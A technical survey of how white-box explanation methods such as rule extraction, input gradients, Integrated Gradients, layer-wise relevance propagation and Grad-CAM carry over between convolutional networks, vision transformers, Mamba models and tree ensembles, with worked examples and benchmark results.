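# Portability of white-box explanation methods across model architectures

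## What portability means and what explanation methods read

An explanation method is an algorithm that explains a machine-learning model's predictions, usually by relating an input's features to the model's output. This definition comes from *Properties of Explanations*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Many methods produce an attribution, which scores each input feature (such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output.

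*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example using Titanic passenger records. A Naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent once the outcome is known, puts one passenger's chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Taking the logarithm of the classifier's equation turns a product of probabilities into a sum with one term per feature. The terms show that being female raised this passenger's predicted chance of survival, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. This method depends on Naive Bayes multiplying one probability per feature, so it doesn't work for a model with a different formula.

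There are two broad ways to explain neural networks. White-box methods compute the explanation from the model's gradients, activations, weights or modules. Output-only methods, also called black-box or model-agnostic methods, run the model on chosen inputs and use only its outputs. Translucency is the extent to which a method relies on the model's internals, and portability is the range of models to which the method applies. The two are related, since a method that uses some internal part cannot run on a model without that part, but the literature has often conflated them.

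### The architectures

A model's architecture consists of its operations and how they connect, but not the weights learned in training. Five kinds of architecture matter here.

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. These sums form a grid called a feature map, which keeps the layout of the image, so a high value at the upper left of the map comes from something at the upper left of the image. Between convolutional layers, the network applies a nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and pooling, which shrinks a map by taking the average or maximum of neighbouring values.

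A transformer works on tokens. In text a token is a word or part of a word, and in a vision transformer it is a square patch of the image. Each token has a vector, and attention layers move information between these vectors. For every token i, the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The weight that links token i to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d),

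where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can draw on. This normalized exponential is the softmax, and it makes the weights for each token positive and gives them a total of one. The output for token i is the sum of a(i, j)v(j) over j, and the table of all the weights is the attention matrix. Each layer adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Normalization steps rescale the vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every entry comes to depend on all the others. Many vision transformers also carry a class token, an extra token that matches no patch and whose final vector goes to the classifier.

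Linear attention replaces the exp(q·k) in softmax attention with a product φ(q)·φ(k) for some function φ, so the model can add up the terms in k and v once and reuse the total for every query. Computation then grows linearly with input length, rather than quadratically as in softmax attention. The model never has to build the attention matrix, although a researcher can compute it afterwards.

A state-space model, such as Mamba, reads a sequence in order and carries information forward in a hidden state:

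h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t),  y(t) = C h(t).

Here x(t) is the current input, h(t) the state and y(t) the output. In Mamba, B, C and the rate at which old information fades all depend on the current input. An early token can affect a later one only through the state, and the calculation has no attention matrix.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are made of decision trees rather than neural network layers. Each tree compares features with thresholds, one after another, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number, and the ensemble adds or averages the numbers from its trees. Because the output changes in steps, its gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps, so methods that read gradients get no useful information from it.

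### Rule extraction and the history of the term

Portability first became a concern in the 1990s, when researchers tried to turn small trained networks into readable if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the problem and dates the first method to 1988.

Much of the early work translated a network into rules one unit at a time. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes an algorithm called SUBSET, which searches a unit's incoming weights for every combination whose sum exceeds the unit's threshold and turns each one into a rule. A unit with N inputs has 2ᴺ combinations, so the search needs shortcuts. A worse problem is that the rules mean little unless the unit is nearly always either fully on or fully off and stands for a recognizable concept, and ordinary training guarantees neither.

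One solution was to build networks suited to rule extraction. RULEX, another of the methods Duch lists, uses a network in which each hidden unit covers its own region of the input space and some weights stay fixed during training. RuleNet uses a three-layer network designed to turn one string of characters into another. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks that had expert rules built into them before training. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, objected that such requirements exclude most existing networks, whose builders had given little thought to rule extraction.

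Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that avoids the requirements by building a decision tree to imitate the network without looking inside it. At each branching point, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions higher up the tree, uses the network to classify them, and picks the test that best separates the classes, after considering at least 1,000 cases. It then expands the node with the largest potential gain, measured as the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. On four data sets, the finished trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases, and were more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, learned directly from the data.

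Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN makes no demands on a network's architecture or training, and that it would work equally well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not a network. Their reasoning about what the algorithm reads is sound, but they did not test it. Every network in their experiments had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. They also noted that three earlier algorithms needed no special network but assumed that each hidden unit behaves roughly like an on-off switch. Such an algorithm will still run and produce rules on a network that breaks this assumption.

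The literature cites different sources for the term "portability". Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a synthesis of more than 50 surveys, refer readers to Yao (2005), *Knowledge extracted from trained neural networks*. Yao's main subject was what to do with rules after extracting them, and the idea is about ten years older. El Mekkaoui and colleagues credit it to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, whose taxonomy was later refined by Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) in *Truth will come to light*. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list five dimensions in the taxonomy: the form of the rules, translucency, portability across architectures and training regimes, the quality of the rules, and the complexity of the algorithm. Duch's list of criteria, which cites the same 1995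 survey, has "specialized network training schemes" where one would expect portability, so the label may have settled a little later than the concept. Both accounts trace the original concern, whether a method needs a special network, to 1995.

Later authors widened the definition of portability. *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions* (Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj, 2014) defines it as how well a technique covers the set of available models, without mentioning neural networks. In 2018, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec listed portability among four properties of explanation methods, a list that Molnar repeats for a larger readership in *Properties of Explanations*. The other three are translucency, as defined above; expressive power, which is the language of the explanation, such as rules, trees or a weighted sum; and algorithmic complexity, which is the amount of computation required. Molnar describes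 a trade-off between translucency and portability, in which methods that use a model's internals have more information to work with but apply to fewer models.

Schwalbe and Finzel treat portability, translucency and transferability as synonyms for how much a method depends on access to a model's internals. El Mekkaoui and colleagues separate these dimensions in their table of definitions, but they define portability inconsistently. In the table, a method is "unconstrained" if it requires no changes to the network's structure or training. A few pages later, they describe portable methods as those that use no internal information. A method that reads the weights of any ordinary network without requiring changes meets the table's definition but not the later one.

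### Must a white-box method be specific to one architecture?

The best practical case for output-only methods comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Suppose that people in a hospital or a marketing department have learned to read a classifier's explanations, and someone replaces the classifier with a better one of a different type. They usually have to replace the explanation method too and learn to use a new one. A general method spares them this and also lets them directly compare how two different models treat the same case. The argument is stronger now that models change more often, though the computation that output-only methods require counts against it.

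Some white-box methods still work when the model changes. Thrun's own method, Validity Interval Analysis, is an early example. It assigns each unit an interval that must contain the unit's activation. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using the weights and linear programming (finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints) to shrink the intervals, removing only activations that are provably impossible. To test the rule "if the input lies in this region, the class is C", the algorithm assumes that some input in the region gets a different class. If the intervals then contradict one another, the rule holds for every input in the region.

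The method requires the network's weights and biases, so it is fully white-box. Yet Thrun designed it for any network of the usual kind trained by backpropagation, and it requires neither special training nor individually meaningful units. Thrun says it also extends to networks without layers and to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, although the experiments did not cover recurrent networks. Schwalbe and Finzel mistakenly call it "model-agnostic", a term they define as needing only inputs and outputs. People who treat portability and access to internals as a single scale will tend to make this mistake when they notice that a method works on many networks.

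### What methods read, in order

White-box methods differ a good deal in how much they require of a model. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| What the method reads | What the model must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Inputs that the user can vary | TREPAN, LIME |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | A differentiable path from input to output | Sensitivity analysis |
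| Activations of a chosen layer | A layer whose units still correspond to places in the input | Grad-CAM |
| Attention matrices | Softmax attention, or something that can stand in for it | Attention maps |
| Every module, each with its own rule | A suitable rule for each kind of operation | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Activations, through a dictionary learned from them | The particular trained model | Sparse autoencoders |

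Input gradients require only a differentiable model, and they depend only on the function the model computes, a property known as implementation invariance. Methods that read a chosen layer require more of the architecture. Class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, assumes that the last convolutional layer feeds an averaging step and that the averages go straight to the classifier. As Schwalbe and Finzel describe it, Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, so it doesn't need that assumption, but the user must still choose a layer whose activations form a map.

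Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes a score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, a property called conservation. Every operation along the way needs a rule for dividing up the score. If even one lacks a suitable rule, the procedure stops or no longer conserves the total. The method arguably belongs above attention maps in the table, because someone can always write a missing rule, while a model without an attention matrix has to be rewritten to include one.

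Sparse autoencoders belong at the bottom for a different reason. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The training procedure requires little of the architecture, but the resulting dictionary describes only the model it was trained on.

### Access and consistency

A method's place in the table depends on the model's design, not on who holds the weights. A company may sell access to a transformer through an interface that returns only text. Attention maps are still defined for that model, and the company's engineers can compute them, but customers cannot. Anyone can download the weights of an openly published Mamba model, but it has no attention matrix to inspect.

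Access to outputs also varies. Schwalbe and Finzel note that methods for explaining classifiers often need a continuous score for a class, not just the final label. RISE, for example, dims random parts of an image and measures how the model's confidence changes. TREPAN needs only labels from the model, but it uses the training data to generate realistic inputs, and an outsider may not have that data.

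Consistency is also distinct from portability. *Properties of Explanations* defines it as how much explanations differ between models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. For example, the same method might produce different explanations for a support vector machine and a linear regression model. This does not make the method less portable. The two models may have reached similar predictions from different features (the "Rashomon effect"), in which case a faithful method should produce different explanations. Agreement is desirable only when the models rely on similar relationships.

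### Three questions to put to each case

When someone carries a method to a new architecture, there are three things to find out.

1. Is the method defined there? The model must contain what the method reads, or something that can take its place.
2. Does its mathematical guarantee survive? A repaired version may run and still lose the property that justified the original, such as conservation.
3. Does it perform as well? That includes faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks.

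Validity Interval Analysis, as published, is undefined on a modern transformer. The standard version assumes that each unit's output never falls when its input rises, and that the constraints between layers are linear. A transformer breaks both assumptions, because GELU, a common activation function in transformers, falls before it rises, and attention multiplies activations by one another. Extending the method to these operations would require new bounds and a new proof that the bounds never exclude a possible activation.

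The method still applies when more layers of the original kind are added, and any rule it confirms is still guaranteed to be true of the network. But Thrun warned that it can miss correct rules, because linear programming handles the layers separately and leaves the intervals wider than necessary. Coverage was already a problem for a network with only five hidden units, which modelled a robot arm. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the possible joint positions, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%.

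## Input gradients: defined for every differentiable model, but shaped by each one

The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Three common attribution methods use this gradient.

- The plain gradient scores feature i as ∂F/∂xᵢ. For images, researchers usually take the absolute value and call the result a saliency map.
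- Gradient times input scores it as xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.
- Integrated Gradients scores it as (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where x′ is a baseline input such as a black image.

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Explainability*), so gradient times input gives each feature's term in the sum. Nonlinear functions are harder, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero too, and both methods attribute nothing to x even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

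Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix this. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a form of conservation called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise users to check that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and to use more points if they don't.

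### Why the architecture drops out

These formulas contain no terms for layers, units or attention. They require only a differentiable function, and the software that trains a network by backpropagation can already compute the derivative. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas methods that use only the model's outputs may need thousands of runs.

Gradients have implementation invariance because of the chain rule. Backpropagation goes through the layers, but if f depends on g through an intermediate quantity h, then ∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g, which is the same whichever h the designer chose.

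Suppose network A outputs x₁. Network B computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then outputs h₁ − h₂, which is also x₁. In network B, x₂ raises the output through h₁ and lowers it equally through h₂, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 − 1 = 0. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, gradient times input gives (1, 0) for both networks.

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation send the output's score back only through positive contributions. Under this rule, x₁ gets the whole score of 1 in network A. In network B, h₁ = 2 adds to the output and h₂ = 1 subtracts from it, so the whole score goes to h₁ and is split equally between its two inputs. The result is (0.5, 0.5), which gives half the credit to a feature that has no effect on the output.

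Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example with ReLU units. One network computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and the other computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the two networks different scores, and so does DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

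Implementation invariance matters even within one architecture, because training can produce different weights that compute the same function. When a method is implementation invariant, two models' explanations can differ only if their functions differ. Scores from other methods may carry information about the architecture, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

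### Models without a usable gradient

Tree ensembles are the clearest case where gradients fail. A tree that outputs 0 when x is below 5 and 1 otherwise has a gradient of zero everywhere except at x = 5, where the gradient is undefined. For an input of x = 8 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients therefore gives x a score of 0, even though x moved the output from 0 to 1. Sampling more points doesn't help, because the completeness proof assumes a continuous function and the tree's output is discontinuous at x = 5.

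Words do not vary continuously, so for text models researchers differentiate with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and then reduce the result to one number per token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes taking the length of the gradient vector, which discards the sign, or multiplying the gradient by the embedding and averaging the entries. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

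Taking gradients with respect to embeddings also weakens implementation invariance, which now applies only to models that compute the same function of the embeddings, even if others compute the same function of the text. For example, doubling every embedding in a language model and adding a layer that halves them again leaves the output for every text unchanged, but makes the gradient vectors half as long. Gradient times input stays the same because the doubled embeddings cancel the halved gradients.

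A pipeline with a non-differentiable step has a similar limit. If a program converts a scanned document to characters and passes them to a classifier, the gradient can reach the character embeddings but not the pixels of the scan, so the explanation covers only what happens after the conversion.

Some gradient-like methods also assume a particular kind of unit. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU, setting the signal to zero if it is negative or if the unit's input was negative in the forward pass. Its scores therefore may not reflect how the output changes with the inputs. In the first of the two ReLU networks above, it always gives x₂ a score of zero, even where raising x₂ lowers the output. In a network without ReLU units, the rule never applies. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that Guided Backpropagation performed much better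 than the plain gradient on ResNet50, a convolutional network with ReLU units, but slightly worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, which use GELU.

### Similar predictions, different gradients

Implementation invariance applies to models that compute exactly the same function. Two models that make similar predictions can have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

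Input gradients also depend on which output is differentiated. A classifier's softmax turns class scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. That amount can be any function of the image, so two classifiers with identical probabilities can have very different class-score gradients. In *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, Srinivas (2021) asks why gradients are informative when their structure "may as well be arbitrary". Srinivas attributes this to an implicit model, inside the classifier, of what images of each class look like. Gradients are informative when that model matches the real data, which ordinary classifier training does not directly optimize for.

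### Pooling and noise in convolutional networks

Architecture therefore affects gradients through the functions that networks of a given design tend to compute. For example, Muzellec and colleagues used the Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns from fine ones in explanation maps for image models. They found that gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies (patterns that change from one pixel to the next) than maps from output-only methods.

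In ResNet50, the gradient's high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, removed much of the noise. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same pattern as a trained one, so the noise comes from the network's design, not its training. Striding, which moves a filter or pooling window more than one pixel at a time, adds to the noise. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, max-pooling with a stride of 1 produced less noise than a stride of 2, though a stride of 4 was about the same as 2.

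Their remedy, FORGrad, removes every frequency in the gradient above a cut-off. This seems to lose little of value, since the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small input changes almost as well as the original. They chose the cut-off by testing a range of values on 1,280 images and keeping the one that gave the most faithful explanations. To measure faithfulness, they compared the model's confidence when the top-ranked pixels were added to a blank image with its confidence when those pixels were removed from the original.

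The best cut-off varied between networks, even within the ResNet family, and between methods on the same network. Two networks that compute the same function would still get the same cut-off, so implementation invariance still holds. But the cut-off has to be calibrated for each model, a step the methods didn't need before.

On fresh images, the filter raised the plain gradient's faithfulness on ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28, and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.24 to 0.31. The results were less consistent on other models. On ConvNeXt, the plain gradient improved from −0.01 to 0.06, but Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. On the vision transformer, five of the seven methods changed by 0.02 or less. The faithfulness measure also favours the filter somewhat, because Muzellec and colleagues used it to choose the cut-off. A second measure, which compares scores with the effect of removing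 random sets of pixels, hardly changed. They reply that this second measure gives higher scores to fine-grained maps even when the maps are meaningless. In their test, random maps scored 0.31 when fine-grained and 0.14 when smooth.

### Patches, products and normalization in transformers

Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small effect on the vision transformer to its lack of max-pooling and striding. They are only partly right about striding, because cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of one patch. This convolution leaves its own pattern in the gradient maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared maps from two ResNets and a vision transformer after the same fine-tuning, and only the transformer's maps showed a grid of 16 × 16-pixel squares, the size of its patches.

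Multiplication and division cause a deeper problem. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) notes that a classical convolutional network with ReLU units is locally a linear function plus a constant, so gradient times input, plus matching terms for the network's biases, adds up exactly to the output. Transformers multiply activations by one another, which breaks this equality. For F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6, but gradient times input gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12.

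Layer normalization has the opposite effect. Scaling a vector up by 1% leaves its normalized version almost unchanged, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is close to zero, and the gradient-times-input scores of its entries sum to nearly zero.

Their correction changes only the backward pass. It treats attention weights, the gates inside activation functions and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants, and it halves the gradient where two branches multiply each other. They tested it on seven vision transformers, all but one of them large, by hiding the top-ranked parts of each image and measuring how far accuracy fell. A larger fall gave a higher score. Gradient times input averaged 30.7, not far above the 25.4 of a random ranking, and rose to 45.1 with the correction. Integrated Gradients scored 32.1. Its attributions also failed to sum to the difference between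 the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, as they should, because 50 points on the line between the two were too few for such irregular functions.

Layer normalization did the most damage when Mehri and colleagues tested the model EVA2-S with a method that sums gradient times input over every layer. The full correction scored 71.7, but without the part for layer normalization it scored 49.9, close to the uncorrected method's 48.0. Leaving out the part for activation functions made almost no difference. The correction did not help in every case, though they call the improvement universal. On a set of medical X-rays, it lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since extended the approach to features from sparse autoencoders, and reports more faithful results.

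These corrections restore conservation but give up implementation invariance. In the x₁x₂ example, treating x₁ as a constant attention weight gives (0, 6), and treating x₂ as the weight gives (6, 0). Either way the scores add up to the output, but they depend on which factor the designer called the weight.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) makes the same trade-off. It writes each layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to its input, and splits the gradient into the matrix and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. It discards the second term as unstable, then averages the first over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image to suppress the patch grid. On four vision transformers, the map's highest-scoring point fell inside the object 51–66% of the time, compared with 30–33% for gradient times input and 32–40% for Integrated Gradients. Landing on the object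 more often doesn't necessarily make a map more faithful, because the model may be relying on the background.

### State-space models

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have examined explanation methods for Mamba in depth, but simple gradients have performed poorly so far. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three parts of Mamba that stop gradient-times-input scores from adding up to the output: its activation function, the dependence of the state update on the current input, and a gate that multiplies the result and doubles the scores.

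One evaluation covered three sizes of Mamba language model on four text tasks, and a vision version on ImageNet. Gradient times input did worse than a random ranking in nine of the 13 comparisons, while Integrated Gradients beat random in all of them. A gradient method that works at one model size can also fail at another within the same architecture. On every text task, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did well on the smallest language model (130 million parameters) but worse than random on both larger ones.

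Integrated Gradients did less well on video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) studied VideoMamba, which scans a clip's tokens in both directions before classifying the clip. Their own method, READ, holds the input-dependent coefficients fixed, so that the final state becomes a sum with one term per token. On a combined test of space and time, Integrated Gradients scored 0.22 to 0.27 across three data sets, compared with 0.39 to 0.55 for READ and 0.47 to 0.61 for MambaLRP. Some of the gap may come from a rough approximation, because they used only 16 points for the integral, while the inventors of Integrated Gradients recommend 20 to 300.

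Scan order also affects the results. In the backward scan, the first frame comes just before the position that the classifier uses. All the existing methods that Trędowicz and colleagues tested, including Integrated Gradients, tended to rank the first frame highest. MambaLRP did so in 67% of one set of 16-frame clips, where chance would give about 6%. The model may rely more on that frame, in which case a faithful explanation should show it. But READ ranked the first frame highest in only 28% of those clips and ranked frames slightly better than MambaLRP on that data set, which suggests that at least part of the preference comes from the methods.

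## Class activation maps: from convolutional networks to vision transformers

Input-gradient methods propagate the derivative back to the pixels and pick up noise from pooling and striding. Class activation maps stop at a late layer whose units still correspond to places in the image. They produce a coarse heatmap, often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges and lays over the image.

### The original method

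Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps, global average pooling reduces each map to one number, and a single linear layer turns those numbers into class scores. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of map k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions, and wₖ for the weight from map k to the class in question. The score is

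S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)].

The second form only changes the order of the sums. The expression in square brackets is the class activation map. Because Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's constant term to zero, the map's average over all positions is the class score. CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the positions, a form of conservation. It needs no gradients.

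AlexNet and VGGnet did not end in average pooling and a linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues replaced their final layers with a convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear classifier, then fine-tuned the modified networks on 1.3 million images. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling and a linear layer, but they altered it in the same way because its last feature maps were only 7 × 7 and larger ones (14 × 14) located objects better. They reported that these changes usually reduced accuracy by 1–2%, but their figures vary more than that. The share of images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

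The paper that introduced class activation maps called the technique "portable", meaning that it suits many computer vision tasks. It was much less portable across models. Anyone with an ordinary VGGnet had to alter and retrain it, and the resulting explanation described the altered network rather than the original. Researchers who built special networks for rule extraction had accepted the same compromise.

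### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by getting the weights from gradients. For a class score y, taken before the softmax, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j),  map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

The ReLU keeps only the positions that count in favour of the class. Removing it raised the object localization error from 59.7% to 75.0% in one test.

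On a network that already has CAM's ending, the two methods agree, and the proof is short.

1. The score is y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).
2. Its derivative with respect to one activation is ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z, which is the same at every position.
3. The average of Z equal numbers is that number, so αₖ = wₖ/Z.

Each Grad-CAM weight αₖ is the CAM weight wₖ divided by Z, a constant factor that disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display. If the network sums each map instead of averaging it, αₖ = wₖ. Apart from scale, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of the CAM map.

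Because the Grad-CAM formula doesn't require the final layers that CAM works only with, Selvaraju and colleagues could use it on networks with fully connected layers, and on systems that write captions or answer questions about images, where y might be the score of a word. On an unmodified VGG-16, 56.5% of Grad-CAM's top-prediction localizations were wrong, against 57.2% for CAM on the version altered for it. With five predictions each, CAM did slightly better, with 45.1% wrong against 46.4%. The unmodified network also classified images more accurately, with an error of 30.4% against 33.4%.

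Unlike CAM, Grad-CAM does not divide the score exactly among positions. Suppose a feature map has two positions with activations 3 and 1, and the rest of the network subtracts the second from the first, giving an output of 2. The gradients are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map no weight and the heatmap is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would have given 3 and −1, which add up to the output of 2. Averaging the gradients is harmless in CAM's network, which treats all positions alike, but it can mislead in networks that don't.

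Selvaraju and colleagues found that localization became steadily worse for maps computed from earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, where units respond to small local features. They recommended the last convolutional layer, which combines class information with usable spatial detail.

### The port to a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps in its later layers, but it has a vector for each patch. When these vectors are arranged by their patches' positions in the image, their first entries form one map, their second entries form another, and so on. The conversion takes four steps.

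1. Drop the class token, which has no place in the image.
2. Arrange the remaining tokens in a grid. The guide *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* gives an example with 145 tokens, of which 144 are patches and form a 12 × 12 grid.
3. Reorder the array so that the channels come before the positions, as software written for convolutional networks expects.
4. Choose a layer that still receives a gradient.

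The last step is easy to get wrong because the obvious choice, the final layer, gives a blank heatmap. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token, and the patches last influence that token in the final attention step. The patch vectors after that step have no effect on the score, so their gradient is exactly zero, which makes every αₖ zero.

MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, a guide to another software toolbox, warns about this and suggests using the normalization step just before the last attention layer, where the patch vectors can still affect the class token through their keys and values. For Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, the guide uses the final normalization. Swin has no class token and averages its final tokens before a linear classifier, which makes it closer to CAM's original network than VGG-16 is, and the proof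 above applies to it directly.

Even at a suitable layer, averaging the gradients loses information that matters in a transformer. In a simplified last layer, the class score is Σⱼ aⱼ(u·vⱼ), where vⱼ is the value vector of patch j, aⱼ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch, and u is the direction that raises the class score. With the attention weights held constant, the gradient with respect to vⱼ is aⱼu. Averaging over patches gives u times the average attention, so Grad-CAM's score for patch j is proportional to u·vⱼ, without the weight aⱼ. A patch that resembles a dog can therefore score high in the heatmap for "dog" even if its attention weight is close to zero.

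Cheng et al. (2025) published examples in which Grad-CAM misses the target objects when applied to a transformer. Their paper introduces a competing method, GradToken, and includes too few examples to show how common such failures are.

### How well Grad-CAM transfers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on a larger scale, with 1,000 images and eight models. In its Pointing Game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random point scores 0.61. A stricter dense-mask score measures the share of the heatmap's total value that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure.

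| Model | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, dense mask | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM++, dense mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
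| MaxViT-S | Attention in blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM loses little from ResNet-50 to the standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On EfficientViT-B2, however, it did worse than a random point, and its dense-mask score was less than half its score on ResNet-50. The perfect pointing scores on the other models overstate how well Grad-CAM locates the object, because the same maps put only 51–60% of their total value on it.

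Grad-CAM fails to recover information about the object's location that is present in EfficientViT-B2's gradients, so the model itself does not seem to be the problem. SmoothGrad scored 0.92 on the Pointing Game for this model, and VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary across noisy copies of an image, had a dense-mask score of 0.57. But both linear-attention models come from the same family, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

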